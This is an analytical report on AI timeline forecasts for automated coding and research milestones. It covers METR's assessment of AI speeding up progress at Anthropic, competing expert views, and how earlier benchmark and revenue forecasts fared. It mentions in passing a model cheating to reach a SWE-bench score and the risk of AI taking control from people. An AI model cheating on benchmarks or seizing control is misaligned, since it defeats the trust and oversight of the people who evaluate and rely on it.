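The group gave uplift the most weight because it has a clearer idea of uplift's value at AC, and because uplift minus one grows more nearly exponentially with effective compute than time horizon does, so the date depends less on the shape of the curve. Time horizon is easier to measure than uplift and reflects coding ability more directly than revenue does. The group decided against extrapolating revenue in its December 2025 model, *AI futures timelines and takeoff model*, partly because nobody knew how much revenue would correspond to AGI. It still doesn't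 know, but it now includes revenue as one of its three methods.

The forecasters also adjust the model's output by hand. Eli Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. He had done the same with an earlier model, which predicted a similar milestone for December 2028 when he said 2030, and he now thinks his own date was the better one. Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident and cut its 70% chance of AC by January 2030 to 60%. Lifland and colleagues published these final forecasts for AC:

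| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three used the same model and had access to the same evidence, yet their medians are up to 26 months apart and their 90% dates up to 40 years apart.

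### Agreement between the methods

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him basically the same answer "independently", and this made him slightly more confident. He guessed the inputs without working out what dates they implied, so he could not have tuned them to make the dates match. But a general feeling that AC was a year or two away could still have influenced every guess. The group admits that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland also looked at the results of the simplified uplift model before choosing his uplift inputs.

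A forecaster's feeling about when AC will arrive can influence the anchors more than other parts of the forecast, because there are no data to correct them. Someone who expects AC soon may find a one-year time horizon and a 20x uplift sufficient, while someone who expects it late may find higher thresholds for both just as plausible. If the resulting dates agree, that mainly shows that the forecaster's beliefs are consistent with each other.

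The methods also rely on the same simulation of future progress. If capability grew at three quarters of the simulated rate, perhaps because companies built fewer data centres, a 16-month wait would become 21 months under every method, so the three forecast dates would still agree but all be too early. Halstead notes that the group had not updated some of the data behind this simulation since December.

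Much of the remaining evidence comes from Anthropic. The estimate of how fast uplift is growing relies on surveys of Anthropic's staff, corrected with the company's own capability index, and METR had judged a related staff survey to be weak evidence. The forecasters based their revenue growth rate on Anthropic's sales, which they expected to slow. Anthropic's models also had the longest time horizons on METR's chart at the time, apart from the disputed result for GPT-5.6 Sol. An unusually good year at Anthropic would therefore make the AC forecasts from all three methods too early.

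A standard formula shows how much shared errors matter. If *n* estimates each have a typical error *s*, and the errors have a correlation *ρ*, then

typical error of the average = s × √((1 + (n − 1) × ρ) ÷ n)

Suppose each of the three methods is typically off by 18 months. If their errors are uncorrelated, the average of the three is off by about 10 months. If the correlation is 0.8, the average is off by about 17 months, so adding the second and third methods improves the forecast by only about a month. Forecasters can't tell which case applies from how far apart the three dates are, because an error shared by all three methods shifts every date equally.

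The mixture doesn't assume that the methods are independent. When three forecasts agree, mixing them gives a range about as wide as one of them. Kokotajlo's range became slightly narrower only because he adjusted it by hand.

He also saw support in a fourth method, which measures how fast the world is moving through the *AI 2027* scenario and stretches the scenario's dates to match. AC would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's speed, and in early 2028 at 60%. But the speed estimate partly relies on uplift too, so this is not a fully separate check either.

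### The update of 10 November 2026

Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts, which focused on the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), to much earlier dates. In August, Kokotajlo had given SAR an even chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median was around 2030. In November, all the authors expected SAR in 2027 and put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

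METR's figures imply that AI makes progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The *AI 2027* scenario reaches that speed-up about five months later, in spring 2027, so real progress is ahead of the scenario on this measure. In August the same group had judged real progress to be slower than the scenario, with uplift in AI research well behind schedule. The five-month lead depends on METR's central estimates. At the bottom of its range, the speed-up would be only 1.2x, and the lead would shrink or disappear.

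The group used several methods to turn this evidence into a date for SAR.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
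| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | Sometime in 2027 |
| AI Futures model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The research-taste method gives two dates, and the second allows for uncertainty in the inputs. Davidson's model gives 2027 only if we assume that better software can keep accelerating progress without more computing power.

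The last method gives the earliest date partly because it allows for AI speeding up research further. It also tends to keep simulations in which AI is already a good researcher. In the median simulation, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. If the group also requires a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the date moves later, because the remaining simulations accelerate more slowly.

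The filter is a questionable way to use a surprising measurement. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's forecast had given a speed-up of at least 1.7x by November 2026 less than a 4% chance, or odds below 1 to 24. Someone who believed that forecast should now consider such a speed-up more likely than not only if METR's findings were more than 24 times as likely with it as without it. The authors instead concluded that their model had been wrong and looked for the cause, but they call this analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. The filter therefore keeps the few simulations from a faulty model that match one measurement. These may match it for the wrong reasons, which would make them a poor guide to what happens next.

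The result also surprised people outside AI Futures Project. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, and METR's own team was surprised too. This makes it less likely that a quirk in AI Futures Project's model caused the surprise, although all these people may have shared the same assumptions.

The November methods have even more in common than the August ones. METR's findings, the uplift reports and the automation figures all come from Anthropic. None of the simple extrapolations uses METR's time horizons or revenue, and Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed. The update also predates METR's tests of 20 November, in which models still did poorly at work that requires judgement. That weakness would delay SAR in particular.

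The METR report was the biggest influence on the new forecasts, so they share its weaknesses, including the redactions. According to Mother Jones, one of the report's authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR now requires staff in that position to withdraw from the work.

Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They say their modelling may contain errors, but think these are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions. They also warn that staff may overstate uplift, which would make even mid-2028 too early on that method. On the other hand, most of the simple methods leave out any further acceleration from AI doing more of the research.

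The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. If SAR has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent that, the overall chance falls to 42%. The authors call for a pause across the industry, so they hope the assumption will turn out to be false.

Their dates have moved a long way in both directions. In January 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the group had just moved its forecasts later, with Kokotajlo saying "around 2030" and the model's forecast for superintelligence at 2034. *Q1 2026 timelines update* then moved Kokotajlo's median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August his median was November 2027, and by November he expected SAR, a harder milestone, in 2027. His August range for AC, from January 2027 to April 2030, contains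 all of his earlier medians from that year, so it is more useful for planning than the August median.

### Other readings of the same evidence

Zvi puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". If nobody slows development, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028. He thinks the METR report roughly matched what people should already have expected from Anthropic's and OpenAI's statements and the general trend. If he is right, a forecaster who had been paying attention had little reason to move a date by years because of it. He also warns that past data are noisy and that a small change in how fast progress accelerates can shift the date dramatically.

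In *AI #194*, Zvi accepts that some of the large revisions corrected earlier mistakes but thinks people revised further than those mistakes justified. He advises readers to prepare both for great disruption in 2027 and for a 2029 in which things look mostly normal. If a forecaster's medians are well calibrated, half of the events will happen later than predicted, so a quiet 2027 would count against the early forecasts without refuting them.

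Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, puts the chance that superintelligence arrives within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow. He was speaking as a private citizen in an interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). By superintelligence he means AI much better than people at almost everything, which is a higher bar than TED-AI, so his forecast is closer to AI Futures Project's 35–65% than it looks.

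Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes Christiano on two recent developments that changed his mind. One was how well AI did on research problems in mathematics and computer science. The other was evidence from METR and Anthropic that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, despite diminishing returns and limited computing power. The mathematical results give his new view some support from outside Anthropic, but they come from the field where a computer can most easily check the answers.

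Christiano doesn't derive his one-in-three estimate from a model like AI Futures Project's. In his lectures, which 80,000 Hours published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he says that any figure for the related risk of AI taking control from people is a subjective opinion, because no quantitative model or set of comparable past events supports a number.

Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*. AI researcher Ege Erdil expects slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Erdil sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed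 that their probabilities are not hugely different. Moving from 20% to 50% quadruples the odds, so evidence four times as likely if the forecast is true as if it is false would be enough to raise Erdil's estimate to 50%.

Some people who expect slower progress dispute what caused the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. They leave open how much came from AI. If spending was the main cause, progress should slow when spending growth does, whereas AI that improves AI could keep the acceleration going. METR ruled out training compute as the main explanation after seeing Anthropic's internal figures, which the economists can't check. But METR also thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025.

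Progress can also accelerate because of a new kind of model, which can raise the pace for a while without making the next improvement come any sooner. In April 2026, Epoch AI found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models. It had fitted several curves to past results and checked how well each predicted data left out of the fit.

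Mother Jones points to data from OpenAI, released about a week after AI Futures Project's update. On a capability index similar to Anthropic's, OpenAI's models were improving only slightly faster than before. SAR could still arrive in 2027, since only one company needs to build it. But OpenAI's researchers also use powerful coding agents, so if AI had caused most of the doubling at Anthropic, one would expect a clearer effect at OpenAI too. Naam uses other internal data from OpenAI and Google, on how often agents succeed at real tasks, to argue that forecasters overestimate both what AI can do and how fast it is improving.

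| Forecaster | Forecast | Evidence they rely on most |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | SAR probably in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
| Christiano | About a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year | Research results and METR's assessment |
| Zvi | SAR in 2027 slightly less likely than not | Company statements and the general trend |
| Naam | Slower progress than the best-known forecasts | Success rates on real work at OpenAI and Google |

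The people who expect the fastest progress give the most weight to evidence of acceleration at one company, while Naam gives the most weight to how reliably AI completes ordinary research tasks. Neither kind of evidence directly shows how long it will be before AI can do all the work of a research team. Measuring both at the same company could settle part of the disagreement.

### Early signs to watch

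Instead of relying on a single date, governments and companies can agree on what evidence would show that AI has begun to accelerate its own development. Ajeya Cotra proposes several such signs in the interview that Mogensen and Stockton summarise:

- **Code that people neither write nor review.** Cotra would watch the share of code changes inside AI companies that AI both mostly writes and mostly reviews. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, but people are still heavily involved in reviewing it.
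- **Decisions that companies leave to AI.** Anthropic's automation index comes close to measuring this, and in August it showed no research done entirely without people.
- **Productivity in randomised trials.** Cotra wants many more of these, including trials that companies run when they introduce new tools to their own staff. METR's experience shows how hard such trials have become to run.
- **The best internal test scores, published on fixed dates.** Cotra points to the *AI 2027* scenario, in which the leading company can hide its lead by releasing products only slightly better than those already available.

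She also recommends the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It asks 100 to 200 AI experts, economists and people with strong forecasting records for predictions six months, one year and five years ahead. The questions go beyond test scores to include AI's effect on hiring and its ability to organise an event in the physical world. Participants explain their reasoning, so readers can later see which view of AI led to better predictions.

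Forecasting questions are useful only if people with different views give different answers. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in the same year, and it could presumably do both. AI passing both tests would therefore not show which of them was right about an intelligence explosion. A better test would be whether AI can run a long research project without help by then.

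Cotra's signs have an advantage over a forecast of AC or SAR, because nobody has to guess what level of revenue or uplift corresponds to the milestone. A company that lets AI write, review and decide has already handed over much of the work. But the signs can mislead, because a company under pressure from rivals may stop reviewing code before its models are reliable, and a cautious one may keep people involved long after it needs them. Someone also has to decide in advance what share of unreviewed code should trigger a response.

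The companies own most of the data and may not want to publish them. They could report to an outside organisation that publishes only an industry-wide figure, but Cotra points out that with so few leading companies, people could guess which one caused a change. A government agency could collect the figures confidentially, as central banks do with financial institutions. Cotra doubts that a small agency with few technical staff would interpret them quickly enough or persuade others to act, and prefers publication so that many researchers can examine them. After the METR report, she again called for far more and better concrete evidence, according to Mother Jones.

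Even public reports may come too slowly. Christiano thinks there is a meaningful risk within six to 12 months. In that time, a company reporting every three months would publish only two to four sets of figures. Forecasters need at least two sets to see any change, and a third to see whether the change is speeding up.

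## The track record of forecasts and indicators

Nobody can grade the forecasts for the Automated Coder or the later milestones yet, but many forecasts with shorter deadlines have resolved.

### Predictions for the end of 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to predict the state of AI a year later, and 421 did. Epoch AI worked with AI Digest and AI Futures Project to analyse the answers. Most of the forecasters were early in their careers. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group expected much faster progress than most people do.

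#### Benchmarks

The starting scores below include results from o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a human expert gets 1.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
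| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The other errors look larger after undoing the logistic curve, with forecasters predicting about half the actual gain on Cybench and twice the actual gain on SWE-bench Verified. Some forecasters had expected companies to withhold high Cybench scores because they might attract scrutiny.

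Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held down the SWE-bench score, because earlier analyses had estimated the error rate at 5% to 10%. OpenAI's later audit suggests that the highest score possible without cheating was about 84%, so a model would probably have had to cheat to reach the median forecast of 88%.

The accurate FrontierMath forecast also means less than it seems to, because people had predicted the score on a faulty test. Epoch AI later had to address errors in 42% of the problems. The release of o3 also shifted the median forecast from about 30% below the eventual score to about 10% above it. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the OSWorld forecast and outcome refer to partly different tests.

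AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the accurate benchmark forecasts would naively put the world on track for human-level AI in 2030, the group's median date. But people who expected it after 2030 predicted the benchmarks just as well. Someone can expect high scores and still expect human-level AI to take a long time if they think the scores have little to do with it. Epoch AI sees this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil.

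Earlier forecasters had done much worse. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts of several benchmarks. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition math problems, to be about 13% by mid-2022, but it reached about 50%.

#### Revenue

The AI Digest forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined run rate of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Only 58% of these ranges contained it, compared with 70% to 87% on the benchmark questions.

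Part of the error came from the survey itself, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. The correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents would have guessed too low even with the correct figure, because they expected revenue to double or triple in a year and it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

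#### Public opinion and risk ratings

Forecasters overestimated public concern. At the end of 2024, about 0.4% of Americans named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, but the outcome was about 0.6%. Some respondents had expected job losses and safety worries to attract far more attention.

The organisers also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' dangerous abilities. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three ratings.

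These answers had a Brier score of 0.26. The score is the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better, and someone who always answered 50% would have scored 0.25. Three questions are too few to show a lack of skill, and each outcome depended on a company's decision as well as on what its models could do. A fourth question, on persuasion, has no answer because OpenAI dropped that category.

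### Expert panels and forecasts for 2026

A new model exceeded the median year-end forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* before the survey closed. When it opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon on METR's chart was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) 3.5 hours, and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, which has a time horizon of about four hours on the chart that Naam reproduces.

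The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December implies a doubling about every seven months. Yet the median expert didn't expect AI to reach 80% success on tasks of eight hours or more until 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.2 doublings, and if that takes at least three years, the doubling time is more than two years. The experts may have read "eight hours or more" as a stricter test, or they may have picked a long-range date that felt reasonable without checking it against the trend.

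In an earlier paper from the Forecasting Research Institute, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. After seeing newer results, the institute concluded that here too the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

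Individual forecasters have made similar mistakes. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) checks ten predictions about what AI would and wouldn't do that year. One, made with 80% confidence, was that no AI would play a game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old without special help. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after months of play, and Claude Fable finished a remake of it in June in about 50 hours. Predictions made with 80% confidence should fail one time in five, so this failure alone doesn't show poor judgement.

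Loose wording can make a record look better or worse than it is. The State of AI Report (2026) counted as correct its prediction that a Chinese company would overtake US companies on a major leaderboard, because Kimi K3 had taken first place on a web development leaderboard, though not overall. In the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, a reader pointed out that the Forecasting Research Institute had reported the probability that a scenario would match reality most closely as if it were the probability that the scenario would happen. An analyst who scored the original wording would have graded a different forecast from the one the experts made. The institute promised a correction.

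AI Digest's survey for 2026 closed on 25 January. It asks about benchmarks, revenue, uplift and public opinion at the end of the year, so the organisers can't grade the forecasts yet.

### Dates that moved both ways

The AI Futures Project has published enough forecasts to show how much a careful group's views can change. The table tracks Lifland's median date for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

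| When he gave it | Median date | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2032 | – |
| April 2025 | 2031 | The *AI 2027* timelines model gave early dates |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to that model, and METR's finding that AI slowed developers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from the group's new model |
| April 2026 | about mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons and more useful coding agents |

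Most of the changes in 2025 came from building or correcting models, not from surprising events. The change in April 2026 came more from new evidence. In *Q1 2026 timelines update*, Lifland also moved his median for the Automated Coder from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August his median had moved to January 2030, and in November he joined his colleagues in expecting the harder Superhuman AI Researcher milestone in 2027.

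The group also grades the *AI 2027* scenario by comparing its pace with that of real progress. In April 2026 it put real progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August it gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them, and Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast. Sixteen months after the scenario's publication, the world would be four months behind it at a pace of 75%, and less than two months behind at 90%.

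The rise from 65% is an imperfect measure of acceleration because the group changed what it graded. It removed old predictions about benchmarks and computing power, and split its estimate of uplift into separate figures for public and internal models. It had also lowered its estimate of uplift at the scenario's starting point, which makes real progress look slower on that measure.

AI Futures Project thinks the early 2026 section of its scenario, "Coding Automation", was accurate. The events of the next section, in which China merges its AI projects and gives them priority for chips, mostly haven't happened. The scenario also overestimated public concern, as the AI Digest forecasters did. People grading a story can disagree about what it predicted. One reader, commenting on the group's review of its 2025 predictions, asked when the fictional models came out, because a widely shared graph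 seemed to give different dates from the text.

Between 2020 and 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, for the date of the first general AI system moved decades earlier, to about 2031. During 2025 it moved later, to about 2033. To qualify, a system has to direct a robot that assembles a model car, among other tasks, so the forecast is a poor guide to when AI could automate research.

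### titotal's criticism of the AI 2027 model

The corrections that moved Lifland's date in July 2025 followed a long critique by titotal, a pseudonymous writer. The original *AI 2027* model forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. titotal argued that almost nothing in the model had been validated empirically, and that the authors had no data for their assumption of faster-than-exponential growth.

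Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo, and the group paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. He conceded several points:

- A graph the authors had posted on social media didn't show a typical run of the model.
- One of their arguments for faster-than-exponential growth, based on the gap between public and internal models, didn't hold up.
- Their forecasts of when AI would master RE-Bench didn't fit the model's own time-horizon trend, and they might have done better to leave that benchmark out.
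- They hadn't made clear that even their "exponential" case became faster than exponential once AI began to speed up research.

Lifland defended the model's main conclusion, that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. An updated version had medians of 2029 and 2030 but gave a roughly 25% to 40% chance of one by the end of 2027. He thought the chance would be much lower, though still above 10%, without the model's built-in faster-than-exponential growth. He agreed that the exact curve was fairly arbitrary and that the number of inputs set by judgement was a reason to distrust the forecast.

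One smaller dispute has since been resolved in the authors' favour. titotal objected that they had adjusted the RE-Bench curve by judgement instead of using the curve fitted to the data. They replied that a curve levelling off at 0.5 made no sense when human solutions scored 1.0. By the end of 2025, AI had scored 1.13. The larger dispute is still open because nobody has enough data on very long tasks to know whether the time-horizon trend bends upwards.

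### How well the indicators did

METR's assessment of Anthropic provides a rough test of each indicator. If progress at Anthropic did speed up from October 2025, a good indicator should have shown it well before METR published its assessment in November 2026.

| Indicator | What it showed before autumn 2026 | Later evidence | Early warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Faster doubling since 2024 | New models kept up the pace, then outgrew the tasks | Yes for 2024, unclear since |
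| Public ECI | Faster progress since 2024, no clear change afterwards | Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast on its own index | Yes for 2024, not since |
| Anthropic's index (AECI) | A jump in April 2026 | Later models stayed above the old trend | Yes, but ambiguous |
| Uplift in trials | A slowdown, then small gains | Staff reported very large gains | No |
| Uplift in staff surveys | A rise from 1.25x to 4x | Broadly consistent with METR's estimate | Yes, but hard to interpret |
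| Revenue | Accelerating growth until spring 2026 | Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter | Yes, then misleading |
| Company reports | Fast-rising automation, but reassuring conclusions | METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its warning threshold | Yes from the data, no from the conclusions |
| Expert judgement | Little acceleration in 2026 | A much larger central estimate | Mostly no |

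**Time horizon.** METR originally estimated that AI models' time horizon doubled every seven months, and noted that it might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024. *METR Time Horizons* points out that only six data points supported the faster figure. Even so, that figure predicted the next year's progress better. In May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of METR's tasks, so they could no longer show whether progress had sped up again.

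Epoch AI's public capabilities index (ECI) detected the acceleration in 2024, but it lacked most of the models that would have shown the next acceleration. Anthropic's own index gave an earlier signal. *Over eight months of progress in two* converted Mythos Preview's jump on that index into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon in two months. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, that gives 87 hours, which METR could neither confirm nor rule out.

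Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the old trend, or about five months of progress, while the next release, Claude Opus 4.7, was only one point above it. That made the jump look less important, although Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview and so couldn't show whether Anthropic's best models were still improving faster. In the spring, forecasters could reasonably have read the jump as a one-off. A steeper trend looked more likely only after results from later models, some of them unreleased.

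**Uplift.** Randomised trials are the most rigorous way to measure uplift, but they gave no warning because they tested older tools and heavy AI users increasingly refused to take part. The April 2026 staff survey did better than many critics expected. Its 4x uplift, taken literally, would speed up AI progress by 1.8x under Redwood Research's formula, close to the 1.7x that METR's figures imply for October. The survey's estimate may still have been too high for April, since the models improved over the next six months. In July, Kwa (2026) also inferred a large uplift from Anthropic's code output.

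METR's result can't show how accurate the surveys were, because it is unclear how much uplift is needed to double progress. Cotra argues that because progress also depends on training compute, algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If experiments and labour matter equally in research, labour would have to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she raises the figure to about 10x. That is close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported in October, but Redwood Research's formula gives only 5.3x.

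**Revenue.** Todd found that revenue growth accelerated up to early 2026, which was a useful sign that AI was becoming more valuable. But anyone who relied on Anthropic's third-quarter sales would have concluded that progress was slowing just as METR was finding the opposite.

The detailed figures in Anthropic's reports were more informative than the conclusions. In May, METR objected that the February risk report did not account for acceleration short of full automation. The August report still placed the company below a threshold that METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed.

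Company leaders' public predictions, by contrast, have been too early. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic reported that AI wrote just over 80% of the company's code in May 2026, about eight months after his deadline.

### Greenblatt's forecast for 2026

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published his reasoning in advance, which makes his forecast a useful test of expert judgement. According to Zvi, he expected AI to speed up AI progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. METR's figures imply a speedup of about 1.7x, two to five times the gain he expected.

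Greenblatt set out his expectations in late 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. He extended METR's trend to a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview passed both marks by May. He also expected AI to make research engineers 1.75x as productive by the end of 2026. Even if AI sped up all research labour that much, AI progress would be only about 1.2x as fast under Redwood's formula, in line with the range Zvi reports.

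His view of how engineering speed affects progress looks better than his timing. He thought that making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. A year later, METR's figures imply a 70% speed-up, and staff report an uplift of about 12x. If both are roughly right, his main mistake was expecting that uplift to come much later. This conclusion is tentative, because METR considers the staff polls very weak evidence.

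Greenblatt also worked out what would have to happen if Anthropic was right to expect "powerful AI", roughly Nobel-level ability in most fields, by early 2027. Engineers would be about five times as productive by September 2026, and AI would complete most engineering tasks that take people many months. Anthropic's staff reported an even larger productivity gain. But OpenAI's agents were far from completing months-long tasks in October, when they finished only 35% of its four-to-eight-hour research tasks unaided. Although the figures come from different companies, a forecaster who checked only one of these indicators could have thought Anthropic's prediction was on schedule or had failed, depending on which one they chose.

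METR's estimate is too uncertain to judge Greenblatt's forecast conclusively. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the acceleration falls to 1.4x when METR includes other companies' models. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, progress was about 1.3x as fast as it would have been without AI's help, the top of Greenblatt's range.

### Few independent tests

Even the resolved forecasts provide less evidence than one might expect from their number. The five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey tend to rise together, so one strong model can make forecasts too low on all of them at once. A question also has only one outcome to learn from, even if hundreds of people answer it.

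Suppose one forecaster is right 80% of the time and another 60%. On ten independent questions, the weaker one has about a one-in-six chance of getting eight or more right. If the answers are correlated, it takes even more questions to tell the two apart.

The indicators have short histories too. Anthropic fitted its pre-Mythos trend to eight models, and its automation index goes back only to February 2026. Most indicators have therefore had one or two chances to detect an acceleration, and analysts can explain each success or failure in several ways.

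Nearly every graded question concerns a score, a sales figure or a company's decision, and a forecaster can predict all of these well while being wrong about what they mean for automated research. Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI is a much broader claim, and it will face an early test in July 2027. Greenblatt proposed counting it as failed if AI still clearly can't automate AI research, remote scientific work or most white-collar jobs by then. In late 2025 he gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true.
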